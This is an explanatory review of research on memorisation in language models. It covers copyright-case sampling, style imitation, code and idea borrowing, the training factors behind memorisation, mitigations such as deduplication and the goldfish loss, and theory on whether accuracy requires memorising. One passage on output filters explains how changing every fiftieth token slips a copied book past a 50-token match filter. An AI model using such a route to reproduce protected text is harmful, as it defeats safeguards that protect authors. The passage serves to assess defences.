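The largest samples of real use come from lawsuits against OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for articles by the news organisations suing the company and found 24 verbatim reproductions, or about one per 830,000 conversations. The plaintiffs' experts found lower rates, and the longest passages were 29 and 43 words. In a related case about books, OpenAI puts the rate at no more than 0.00007% of conversations, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

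These figures are consistent with the overlap rates of 7% to 15%. Aerni and colleagues measured the share of an answer's characters that fell within strings of about nine words found on any web page. OpenAI measured the share of conversations that reproduced one of a fixed list of articles, and most conversations have nothing to do with those articles. A tenth of an answer could match text on the web without OpenAI's search counting it.

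OpenAI is also a party to the dispute, and the plaintiffs asked the court to bar it from relying on the sample (The New York Times, *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026*, 2026). They accuse OpenAI of deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

Copied text may still come with its source. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that experts for the two sides identified 68 alleged reproductions in 108 million conversations, and that OpenAI's expert judged the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. Attribution was less reliable in a study by Aerni and colleagues, where models reproduced quotations from interviews and films but sometimes named the wrong speaker or none.

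### Imitating an author

A model can also copy from its context. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three Amazon reviews by one person and asked them to review a different kind of product in that person's style. They did this for 100 reviewers, with two sets of reviews each. For a human baseline, they compared three of each person's reviews with three of their others.

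They counted identical sentences and scored the reuse of phrases. The score for two sentences is the number of three-word sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct three-word sequences in both. One reviewer wrote "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and a model wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". These sentences share five of ten distinct sequences, so the score is 0.5. The table shows the average of the highest score for each reviewer. The ranges cover two prompts, one of which included an instruction not to copy.

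| Writer | Identical sentences | Average highest score |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers themselves | 58 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 690–743 | 0.90–0.92 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 34–47 | 0.28–0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11–17 | 0.23–0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2–38 | 0.09–0.22 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 1–13 | 0.10–0.29 |
| GPT 5.2 | 2–3 | 0.15–0.16 |

Five of the six models reused a reviewer's phrases less than the reviewers reused their own. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the human comparison covers 300 reviews, while each model wrote only 200 per prompt. Scaled down to 200 reviews, the human count would be about 39 identical sentences, close to DeepSeek's figures and the higher of Grok's.

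Gemini was the exception, and it was also the most successful imitator. A program that compares writing styles attributed 32.5% of Gemini's reviews to the person it was imitating, and at most 2.5% of any other model's. Gupta and Ishihara conclude that Gemini's success came largely from copying. Telling Gemini not to copy made little difference, whereas the same instruction reduced Grok's identical sentences from 38 to 2. Since the original reviews were in the prompt, the experiment doesn't measure what the models recite from their weights.

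### Code that does the same thing

Two pieces of code can do the same job with little text in common. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reproduce the logic of functions (self-contained parts of a program) from their training data while writing the code differently.

They compared pairs of related models. The "target" had trained on the collection containing the functions, while the "reference" was usually a version from before that training.

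1. The researchers selected functions with logic that an owner might want to protect, such as business rules. Most groups had 5,000.
2. They gave both models the line that names a function and its inputs, along with some of the code before it, and had them write the rest.
3. An AI coding agent ran the original and both new versions on about ten sets of inputs and compared the results.
4. A function counted as functionally memorised if the target's version matched the original on at least 80% of the inputs, the reference's version did not, and the target's wording differed substantially from the original.

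In the main setting, with OLMo 3 32B and Python functions, the target model reproduced 1.6% of the functions nearly word for word. But the reference model reproduced 1.2%, either because its own training data contained similar code or because the code was predictable. Only about 0.5% of the functions were reproduced by the target model but not by the reference model.

By this test, across all models and programming languages, the models had memorised 0.3% to 1.0% of functions nearly verbatim and had functionally memorised 0.3% to 3.4%. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The target model wrote code with a completely different structure that gave the same results as the original on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's code matched on none of them.

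The comparison is an imperfect leave-one-out test because the target trained on much more than the selected functions and may therefore have become better at programming in general. This is a weak explanation for the city values, though, because they are hard to deduce from a function's name. Even where the model learned the logic in training, that logic may have come from several sources. Python functions whose behaviour the target reproduced in different words had an average of 83 close equivalents in the training data, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce.

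### Borrowed research ideas

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for unacknowledged borrowing in 50 research documents written by AI systems. These were 36 new proposals written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plus four proposals and ten papers that earlier projects had published as examples of their systems' work.

The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that its method corresponded step by step to one or two earlier papers, and a 4 meant that it combined large parts of two or three. The researchers then asked those papers' authors to check the claims, and they confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 documents, or 24%. The total was 36% when it included claims that the researchers couldn't verify because they couldn't reach the earlier papers' authors.

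One proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matched a 2023 paper on measuring a model's confidence in its answers. It described a "resonance graph" in place of the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are connected. The paper's authors confirmed the match.

The experts had instructions to assume plagiarism, which could have raised their scores. The original authors' check partly corrects for this, and in four cases they lowered the score by at least two points. No human-written proposals went through the same process, which is a more serious limitation. Human researchers also reinvent or borrow methods without credit, so it isn't clear how much worse the AI systems were.

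The study also doesn't establish where the ideas came from. The system that wrote the new proposals first fetched related papers, so a source may have been in its context rather than its weights. The model may also have arrived at the same method independently. The earlier authors may deserve a citation in any of these cases, as with Smith's forgotten article in Earp and colleagues' hypothetical case.

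### What text matching can catch

| Kind of reuse | Can text matching find it? |
|---|---|
| A long passage copied word for word | Yes, if the search covers the source |
| A common phrase | Yes, but the match isn't evidence of copying |
| A sentence with a few words changed | Yes, if the search allows near matches |
| Code rewritten to do the same thing | Rarely |
| A research method described in new terms | Not in the tests so far |

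For OLMo 3 32B, a standard text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions flagged by running the code. Looser thresholds help a little. In the main Python test, when allowed to wrongly flag 1% of the non-matching functions, text measures found 26% to 29% of the functional matches and the best language model judge found 68%. Only about 2% of the functions were real matches, so for every 10,000 functions that judge would correctly flag about 134 and wrongly flag about 98. Running the code can distinguish the correct flags from the wrong ones, but it takes the agent about two minutes per Python function.

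To test plagiarism detectors on research ideas, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. They tried Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, on 36 of these, and neither detected any. When they gave a language model both the proposal and its source, it recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When models had to search for the source themselves, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the right paper.

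## What raises and lowers memorisation

Whether a model memorises a passage depends on how often the passage appears in the training text, how large the model is, how much other text it trains on, and when in training the passage appears. Researchers can learn little about each cause separately from finished commercial models. A famous paragraph, for example, has many copies online and may also be easy to predict, so nobody can tell which of these led a model to memorise it. Researchers therefore train models on text in which they control the number of copies.

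Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained eight such models, one for each combination of size (1 or 8 billion weights), amount of text (100 or 500 billion tokens) and version of the text (with or without insertions). The insertions included book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each one to appear 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, or to be left out as a control. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched an insertion, to keep the counts accurate. The inserted copies made up 0.08% of the smaller collection and 0.016% of the larger one, and did not lower the models' general performance.

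### Repetition and model size

In *Hubble*, memorisation rose with the number of copies, and the larger models memorised texts after fewer copies. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) measured both effects with much longer passages. They trained models of three sizes on 83 billion tokens, 98% of them from educational web pages and 2% from old books. Each group of 500 book excerpts appeared a fixed number of times, from 1 to 128. They then prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of each excerpt. The table gives the length in tokens of the longest exact continuation and, in brackets, the number of excerpts that reached it.

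| Model size | 8 copies | 16 copies | 32 copies | 64 copies | 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | None | 50 (1) | 3,000 (1) | 5,000 (1) | 7,000 (1) |
| 3 billion weights | None | 500 (4) | 7,000 (1) | 7,000 (3) | 8,000 (3) |
| 8 billion weights | 50 (2) | 5,000 (2) | 8,000 (46) | 8,000 (131) | 8,000 (248) |

After training on 128 copies of each excerpt, the largest model reproduced about 6,000 words without an error for half of the excerpts, while the 3-billion-parameter model did so for three excerpts. With fewer than eight copies, no model reproduced more than 50 tokens without an error.

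Even a few copies of a text can affect a model. In the 8-billion-weight *Hubble* model trained on less text, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised the probability the model assigned to it, but exact recall rose above the control level only at 16 copies. A single copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on three standard tests.

### Why some texts need repeating

Models memorise some texts that appear only a few times in their training data. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for what distinguishes these texts. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They compared memorised texts that appear more than five times in the training data ("recited"), memorised texts that appear up to five times ("recollected"),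 and texts that the models had not memorised.

Each training step subtracts a list of numbers u from the weights. The effect on the loss for a particular text is

change in loss = − |g| × |u| × cos(g, u)

where g is the gradient of that text's loss, averaged over the step. The cosine runs from −1 to 1. If it is positive, the step makes the text more probable, and if it is negative, the step makes the text less probable.

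When a training step came from the text itself, the cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited texts, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the others, so memorised texts gained more from each of their own appearances. When a step came from another document, the cosine tended to be negative for recited texts. Ordinary training therefore kept overwriting them, and only further copies restored them. For recollected texts, the cosine stayed close to zero, meaning that other documents changed the weights in directions that hardly affected them. A few copies could therefore be enough for the model to memorise them.

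This is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is limited. Each group contained only 32 texts, the largest model had 6.9 billion weights, and the researchers simulated the training steps from the saved copies. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also point out that when a model appears to have memorised a text after one exposure, it is often reconstructing a template or a frequent pattern. Eichin and colleagues tried to avoid this by excluding code and texts with internal repetition.

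### Dilution and timing

If training on other documents overwrites memorised text, training on more of them should weaken memorisation. In *Hubble*, a text with 256 copies appears about once every 390 million tokens in the smaller collection and once every 2 billion in the larger one. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-weight model trained on the larger collection memorised less on nearly every test than the one trained on the smaller collection. Wei and colleagues call this dilution, and conclude that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the collection.

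Diluting the training data with more text reduces memorisation of a passage only if the added text doesn't contain more copies of it. A password that leaked once becomes rarer as the training data grows, but a well-known novel probably doesn't, because a larger sample of the web contains more quotations from it.

To test whether timing affects memorisation, the researchers trained six more models with 1 billion weights and inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When they came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the copies were spread throughout. Versions of the models saved during training showed that memorisation of the early texts declined once the copies stopped.

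The developers of Pythia predicted an effect of this kind before their experiments. Their first tests found that the order of the training text made no difference, but according to Biderman and colleagues, later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. However, Biderman and colleagues also cite evidence that models memorise new text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training, perhaps because a model needs some command of the language before it can store exact wording.

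Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive text early in training. This takes little extra effort, but the developer has to know which text is sensitive, and some other text then has to come last.

### How much a model can store

A model's size also limits the total amount it can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training models on random tokens. Random tokens follow no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, which makes 704 bits for a sequence of 64 tokens. For N sequences,

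bits memorised = 704 × N − Σ log₂(1 / p_θ(x)), summed over the sequences x

The second term is the number of bits someone with the model would still need to write down the data. It is zero if the model has memorised everything.

As the researchers added sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million weights, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 sequences. Across the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

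Morris and colleagues give the example of a recent model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorise 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token. Suppose, for illustration, that reproducing ordinary text takes 3 bits per token beyond what general knowledge of the language supplies. The model could then memorise at most 0.064% of its training text.

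Other experiments give different limits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for its small models, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises two earlier estimates as a range of 2 to 4. The table applies several values to the same model and text.

| Bits per weight | Total, in billions of bits | Largest share of the training text |
|---|---|---|
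| 0.8 | 6.4 | 0.014% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.036% |
| 3.6 | 28.8 | 0.064% |
| 16 (every bit of a 16-bit weight) | 128 | 0.28% |

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that such estimates are too low because earlier researchers trained too briefly and didn't tune their settings enough. They trained tiny models on random facts for up to 40,000 passes. The number of facts a model could memorise grew exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. If that held generally, models wouldn't have a fixed capacity in bits per weight. But they tested at most 49,920 facts, and their count of weights leaves out a table that grows with the number of people, places and things in the data. Ordinary training also doesn't repeat most facts thousands of times.

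A model can't hold more information than its weights do, whatever the right estimate is. The last row of the table is therefore an upper limit for any training method, and even at that limit the model could store less than 1% of its training text.

But at 3.6 bits per weight, the model could still memorise 0.064% of the collection, which is 9.6 billion tokens, or roughly 70,000 books of 100,000 words. In practice it memorises less, because much of its capacity goes to other things, such as grammar and facts. Limited capacity means that a model can't memorise most of its sources, but it could still memorise any particular one.

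### Removing duplicates

Repetition strongly increases memorisation, so developers can reduce memorisation by deleting repeated text before training. Morris and colleagues divided web text into sequences of 64 tokens, removed every duplicate, and trained small models on different amounts of what remained. They then tested whether each model could complete its training sequences from the first 32 tokens. Models trained on very little text completed all of them. As the amount of text grew, the success rate fell until it nearly matched the rate on text outside the training data, so the remaining successes were ordinary prediction rather than memorisation.

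Xu and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which removing duplicates substantially reduced memorisation without lowering performance on other tasks. Near copies are harder to remove. A news agency's article may appear on hundreds of websites, each with its own headline, advertisements and footer, so a program that looks for identical pages will keep them all. Deleting duplicates also doesn't remove information that people have expressed in different words. In *Hubble*, a model trained on several paraphrases of each biography could still supply the personal details.

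### Skipping tokens in training

The goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation, so that the model never learns to predict them from the text before them. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, write it as

L = − (1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

where Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context for later ones. When it generates text, it has to guess each skipped token from its general knowledge of the language, and a wrong guess takes it away from the original.

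Skipping tokens during training reduces verbatim reproduction much more for long passages than for short phrases. Suppose a model gives each memorised token a probability of 99.9%. It will reproduce 256 tokens in a row 77% of the time. If training skipped a third of those tokens, and the model guesses each skipped token correctly 95% of the time, the figure falls to about 1%. For 16 tokens, the same change lowers it only from 98% to 75%.

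The program must skip the same tokens in every copy of a passage, or the model could learn from one copy what it missed in another. A fixed calculation on the preceding 13 tokens therefore decides whether to skip the next one. This also works when the passage appears in different documents, but changing one word can change which of the next 13 tokens the program skips. From many slightly different copies, the model might eventually learn every token in the passage.

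Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model for 100 further passes through 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 of them with ordinary training and none when training skipped a quarter of the tokens. In a more realistic test, they repeated 2,000 articles 50 times within 20 billion tokens of other text. The model trained with skipping reproduced the articles about as poorly as a model that had never trained on them, and it did not score systematically worse on standard tests. It learned more slowly per token read, however. A model that skips a quarter of its tokens needs about a third more text or computation to learn from as many tokens as it would in ordinary training.

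Larger models have given similar results. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion weights trained this way. Their output overlapped with books inserted into the training data no more than unrelated text would, however often the books appeared. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used the goldfish loss to further train models with 70 and 405 billion weights, and exact copying fell to about the level of text left out of that training. Copying rose slightly for the largest model, probably because it had already memorised some of the skipped tokens. The method can prevent memorisation in new training, but it doesn't remove text the model has already memorised.

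### A change that hides text without removing it

Xu and colleagues found that models reproduced a text most easily when the prompt came from the start of a training sequence, so they moved the repeated excerpts 4,000 tokens into each sequence and filled the space before them with other book text. With 128 copies of an excerpt in training, this lowered the 8-billion-weight model's overlap with the originals from 0.965 to 0.181 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for unrelated texts.

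The model's perplexity on the moved excerpts still fell, from 82 after one copy to 3.6 after 128. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens that a model finds plausible at each step, so a lower value means better prediction, and this drop means that the weights had retained a good deal about the excerpts. At a perplexity of 3.6, the probability of 50 correct tokens in a row is about 1 in 10²⁸, so users would practically never see the text. Starting the prompt with 4,000 tokens of filler might recover more of it, because the prompt would then be closer to the training conditions.

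### Turning memorisation up

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, made memorisation adjustable, but only upwards from its normal level. Their loss mixes the ordinary one with a version that punishes low confidence more heavily:

L = (1 − α) · L_standard + α · L_sharpened

At α = 0, training is normal. The researchers inserted 50 questions from each of five tests into the training text and held back 950. As α rose to 1, all six models became more accurate on the inserted questions from all five tests, while their accuracy on the held-back questions hardly changed. The models' answers also became more alike.

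Zhang and Emami intend the method for research, not as a safeguard. Their experiment shows that a developer can add memorisation without improving performance on new questions. It doesn't show that the memorisation from ordinary training is equally useless, because they never reduced memorisation below that level.

### Correcting the model while it writes

A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the model's activations as it generates text. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, first compare the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the texts in question. If a training text reads "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models can predict "is", but only one can predict the digits. From such differences, the method finds a direction u in the activations that tends to accompany recall and a direction v that makes the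 recalled token less probable. In its basic form, it then changes the activations h as follows:

h′ = h − β(u · h)v, whenever |u · h| is above a threshold

Here β sets the strength of the correction. Below the threshold, nothing changes.

The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model exactly completed 89% of a set of sequences from its training data before the correction and 7% after it. But its perplexity on other text rose by 50%, from 19.5 to 29.2. With another method in the same comparison, the model still completed 30% of the sequences exactly, but its perplexity improved slightly, so a developer who can accept some copying may prefer that method.

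Heavily repeated text was harder to suppress. In a different model, further trained on invented personal records, the correction cut exact reproduction from 77% to 1% for records with three copies, but only from 100% to 84% for records with eight. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the correction.

### Filtering the output

An output filter compares what a model is about to write with protected or training text and blocks any match. To save space, it can use a Bloom filter, a compact table that records a numerical fingerprint of each sequence. A Bloom filter never misses an exact match, but it occasionally flags a new sequence by mistake. Hans and colleagues warn that such filters can miss near copies.

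Changing one token in a passage changes its fingerprint. If a filter blocks any run of 50 tokens that appears in a book, a model that changes every fiftieth token can still output the other 98% of the book, because no unchanged run is longer than 49 tokens. A filter that checked for shorter runs or looser matches would catch this, but it would also block common phrases and legitimate quotations.

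Filters and activation corrections affect only what users see, so someone who bypasses them may still get the memorised text. Chat training can hide text in a similar way, and further training can bring some of it back. Biderman and colleagues argue more generally that researchers rely too much on repairs after training and should study how unwanted behaviour develops. A filter is still useful to a company that can't afford to retrain its model from scratch.

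### How much follows from choices

Most long word-for-word memorisation in these experiments followed from decisions about training. An 8-billion-weight model recited excerpts for thousands of tokens after training on 128 copies of them, but with fewer than eight copies it would have produced no exact run over 50 tokens. *Apertus* reports that training with a different loss left no sign of copying even at 70 billion weights and even for heavily repeated books. Such choices could also explain why commercial models of similar size differ so much in how much of a given book they have memorised, though outsiders rarely know how many copies each developer used.

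Of these choices, removing duplicates has little downside, while the goldfish loss requires extra training. A smaller model memorises less but is usually less capable, so few developers would choose one for this reason alone. Developers don't choose how often the web repeats a speech or a famous opening line, but they can decide how many copies to keep.

The evidence is weakest for the largest commercial models. The largest models in *Hubble* have 8 billion weights and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the text used to train Llama 3. Removing duplicates also doesn't stop models from memorising the few texts they learn after very little repetition. According to Biderman and colleagues, nobody can yet reliably predict, without training a large model, which sequences it will memorise. A developer can therefore greatly reduce the total amount memorised, but would still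 have to test the finished model to find out whether it has memorised a particular passage.

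## Whether an accurate model has to memorise

Developers can prevent most word-for-word recitation with little loss on standard tests. But for some tasks, computer scientists have proved that a model cannot be accurate without retaining information specific to its training examples. The proofs are about what a model retains, which is different from what extraction tests can make it recite.

### Cases that appear only once

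Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, studied classification, in which a program learns to attach labels to examples, such as "bird" to photographs. Feldman defines memorising a label by a leave-one-out test:

mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without example i]

Here S is the training set, xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label and h is the trained model. If the model gives the right label 95% of the time when the example was in its training data and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the score is 0.85. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5.

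A label contains much less information than a passage of text. Suppose the example is the Aldermoor Bridge and the label is its opening year. A model that retains "1931" from the only page that gives the year has memorised the label, even if it can't reproduce any of the page's sentences.

Feldman assumes that data consist of many small groups, such as photographs of one species from one angle, and that a model often can't predict a group's label until it has seen a member. Among n training examples, some groups appear exactly once. Some of these groups make up about 1/n of all cases, so the model is likely to encounter them again, and memorising their examples improves its accuracy. Others are so rare that memorising their examples is practically useless. A single appearance doesn't show which kind of group an example belongs to, so the model has to memorise both kinds to get the improvement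 in accuracy.

The cost of not doing so is

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off training examples the model gets wrong)

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of an item that appeared once in training. Feldman works this out for 50,000 possible items and 50,000 training examples, with the i-th most common item having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are then one-offs, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. If there are ten equally likely labels and the model has to guess, it gets nine in ten of the one-offs wrong and loses 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points. Even the best learner has an error rate of about 15%, because some items never appear in training, so the total rises to about 22%.

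Experiments on images support the argument. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing examples with memorised labels from the training data made models significantly less accurate. Differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect a model, also lowers accuracy. On one set of house-number photographs, it reached 82.7%, compared with 92.8% for ordinary training. But differentially private training adds noise, which may itself cause some of the loss of accuracy.

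The premise that a learner can't tell useful one-off examples from useless ones is less secure. In Feldman's basic model, items have no features that could help it do so, but a garbled web page often looks different from a sound one. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, argue that earlier work wrongly treats valid rare examples and errors alike. They describe tests for telling the two apart, such as checking whether several independently trained models agree about an example. Such tests could spare a model from memorising some errors, but they couldn't show whether a valid rare fact, such as one about the Aldermoor Bridge, will be asked about again.

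### Retaining irrelevant detail

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, went beyond labels to whole examples. They proved that there are tasks for which any learner with near-optimal accuracy satisfies

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

- X is the training data, with n examples of d bits each.
- M is the trained model.
- P is the distribution that the data come from, including every general pattern in them.
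- I(X; M | P) is the mutual information: the number of bits by which seeing the model reduces the uncertainty about X for someone who already knows P.
- Ω(nd) means at least some fixed fraction of nd, however large n and d become.

The training data contain at most nd bits, so the model has to retain a fixed fraction of the data. The retained information is irrelevant to the task, since someone who knew P could make the best possible predictions without it.

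One of these tasks is a simplified version of predicting the next token. Each group has a hidden string of d random bits. A training example is the beginning of one string, cut off at a random length, with some bits flipped at random. In the test, the model gets a new beginning from one of the groups and must predict the next bit. If the training data included only one example from that group, the model's best prediction is the bit that came next in that example. Any position could come up in the test, so the model has to store every bit. It can't distinguish the flipped bits from the correct ones, so it stores the errors as well.

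Suppose d is 1,000 and one bit in ten is flipped. The average example is about 500 bits long, and someone who knew the hidden string would still need about 235 bits to record which bits were flipped. As a model's accuracy approaches the optimum, it has to retain nearly all of those 235 bits for each one-off example. When there are as many groups as training examples, about 37% of the examples are one-offs.

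The theorem holds for any training method and any kind of model. Brown and colleagues conclude that memorising irrelevant detail is a fundamental property of learning, not a quirk of neural networks. But the need to memorise comes from a shortage of data. On some of their tasks, a far smaller model would be just as accurate, and a learner with more examples could find it.

### How more examples reduce the requirement

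In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculated how fast the required memorisation falls as a learner sees more examples of the same kind. They use the same measure of irrelevant information, which they call excess memorisation. In their tasks, a model decides whether a new item belongs to a particular group or is random.

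In one task, the group has a hidden string of d bits, and each member matches it in slightly more than half of the positions. Suppose d is 10,000 and members match the hidden string in 60% of positions. Two members then agree with each other in 52% of positions on average, or 5,200, while unrelated strings agree in 5,000, give or take about 50. A learner with one example can therefore recognise new members by counting agreements, with an error rate of about 2%. If it kept only 1,000 positions, the averages would be 520 and 500, give or take 16, and it would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Each position provides only a little evidence, so the learner has to keep most of the example.

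With ten examples, the learner can take a majority vote at each position. The vote matches the hidden string in about 73% of positions. Keeping 1,000 positions of the vote is enough to bring the error rate down to about 7%, so the learner can discard the rest.

For any learner that does clearly better than guessing, the excess information is at least about d/n, where n is now the number of examples from the group. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

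| Examples of the group (n) | Excess information (d/n) | Share of the group's training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 bits | 100% |
| 10 | 1,000 bits | 1% |
| 100 | 100 bits | 0.01% |

The proof covers n up to a small constant times √d. Here √d is 100, so the last row is at or just outside the edge of that range. Beyond about √d × log d examples, roughly 900 here, the requirement drops almost to zero because the vote recovers the hidden string. In a version of the task with continuous values instead of bits, the lower bound of d/n also holds for larger n, but nobody has found a learner that matches it there.

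The requirement can fall much faster. In a task from Brown and colleagues, all members of a group share fixed values in a few positions and are random elsewhere. When two examples differ in a position, the learner knows that position is irrelevant. With n examples, the excess information is about d/2^(2n), so each further example cuts it to a quarter, from 2,500 bits with one example to 625 with two. This holds only while n is at most a small multiple of log d.

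These bounds also apply to data in which almost no group appears only once. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common groups and 92,000 training examples. Only about nine groups would appear once, so the 2021 theorem would require very little memorisation. But a typical group would have about nine examples, and the d/n bound would still require a model to retain about 1,100 bits for each group.

### From the theorems to language models

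Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu give reasons to think the results carry over to language models. A language model is also a classifier, since it chooses the next token from a fixed vocabulary. It represents similar contexts by similar lists of numbers, which form clusters, and many clusters have few examples in the training data. Predicting text well therefore includes recognising when a context belongs to a rare cluster.

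But the proofs of Brown and colleagues assume that the groups are independent, so that nothing learned from one helps with another. Language does not fit this assumption. A model that has read about many bridges can predict most of the words on a page about an unfamiliar one, and needs the page itself only for a few details, such as the date. Brown and colleagues accept that the assumption is a significant simplification, but believe that weaker versions of their results would hold without it.

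Limited capacity is another reason not to apply the theorems literally. In the next-bit task, a near-optimal model retains almost everything about its one-off examples, but real language models have room for only a small fraction of their training text. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory available for arbitrary facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of weights. So either existing models are well short of the best possible accuracy on rare items, or language requires much less retention than these tasks do, and probably both are true.

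The theorems also concern information stored in the weights rather than text the model outputs. Brown and colleagues recovered over 97% of the bits of one-off examples by querying simple classifiers trained on artificial data, but they leave open how far this is possible in general. Language models can retain much that they don't recite. Xu and colleagues stopped a model from reciting repeated excerpts by moving them within the training sequences, but repetition still made the excerpts about 4.5 bits per token easier to predict. A model could therefore meet a lower bound on retained information without reciting anything.

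The bounds are highest for rare items, whereas recitation increases with repetition. These findings are compatible because 100 copies of one excerpt are not 100 different examples of a kind of text, so they don't help the learner work out which details matter. A passage quoted across the web is also part of the distribution P, so Brown and colleagues' measure doesn't count it as excess. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a model has to recite *1984*.

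A simpler reason an accurate model might have to memorise is that some text is repeated often. If thousands of web pages quote a speech, a model that predicts web text as well as possible has to give the speech's next words a high probability. This applies only to accuracy at predicting duplicates, which developers can remove from the training data.

### Looking facts up instead

A model might look up rare facts instead of storing them in its weights, but if the store of facts is built from the training data, the bound still applies to the model and store together. This is because the theorem's M includes everything the learner produces from that data. Brown and colleagues mention nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new item by finding the most similar training examples. In that case, the "model" is a description of the training data itself. Moving rare details from the weights to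 a store built from the training data therefore doesn't reduce how much the whole system retains.

*T1* (2025) makes a stronger claim about a program that checks whether a + b = c. It uses Brown and colleagues' 2021 theorem to conclude that the weights must hold information that grows with the cube of the range of numbers, and that a calculator reduces this amount to zero. The claim about the calculator is plausible, since a calculator contains no training data. But the claim about the weights is doubtful, because the theorem concerns particular tasks with many unknown groups. Addition follows one rule, which a model could learn without memorising a table of sums. Opening dates follow no such rule, so a tool that supplies them has to contain them.

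*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a model that keeps common knowledge in its weights and specific facts in a database. A different Feldman, with Zhao and colleagues, developed this further in *Co-LMLM* (2026). A program marks the facts in the training text, and the loss excludes them, so training doesn't reward the model for memorising them. The model learns instead to produce a special token wherever a fact belongs. The system then compares the model's internal state with about 240 million stored entries and inserts the closest one into the text. Each entry is linked to its source document.

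The table compares two models with 360 million weights, both trained on Wikipedia. In the last column, the researchers blocked the special token so that the model couldn't look anything up.

| Test | Standard model | With the store | Store blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (difficult factual questions) | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| PopQA (questions about obscure subjects) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
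| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore (accuracy of biographies) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

The store clearly improves accuracy on rare facts, and general language ability stayed about the same. The researchers take the last column as proof that the facts moved out of the weights, but only the T-REx result supports this well. On SimpleQA and PopQA, the standard model had memorised so little that there was hardly anything to move. On biographies, the model with its store blocked still did better than the standard one. Blocking the token also puts the model in a situation that never occurred in training, which may itself lower its scores.

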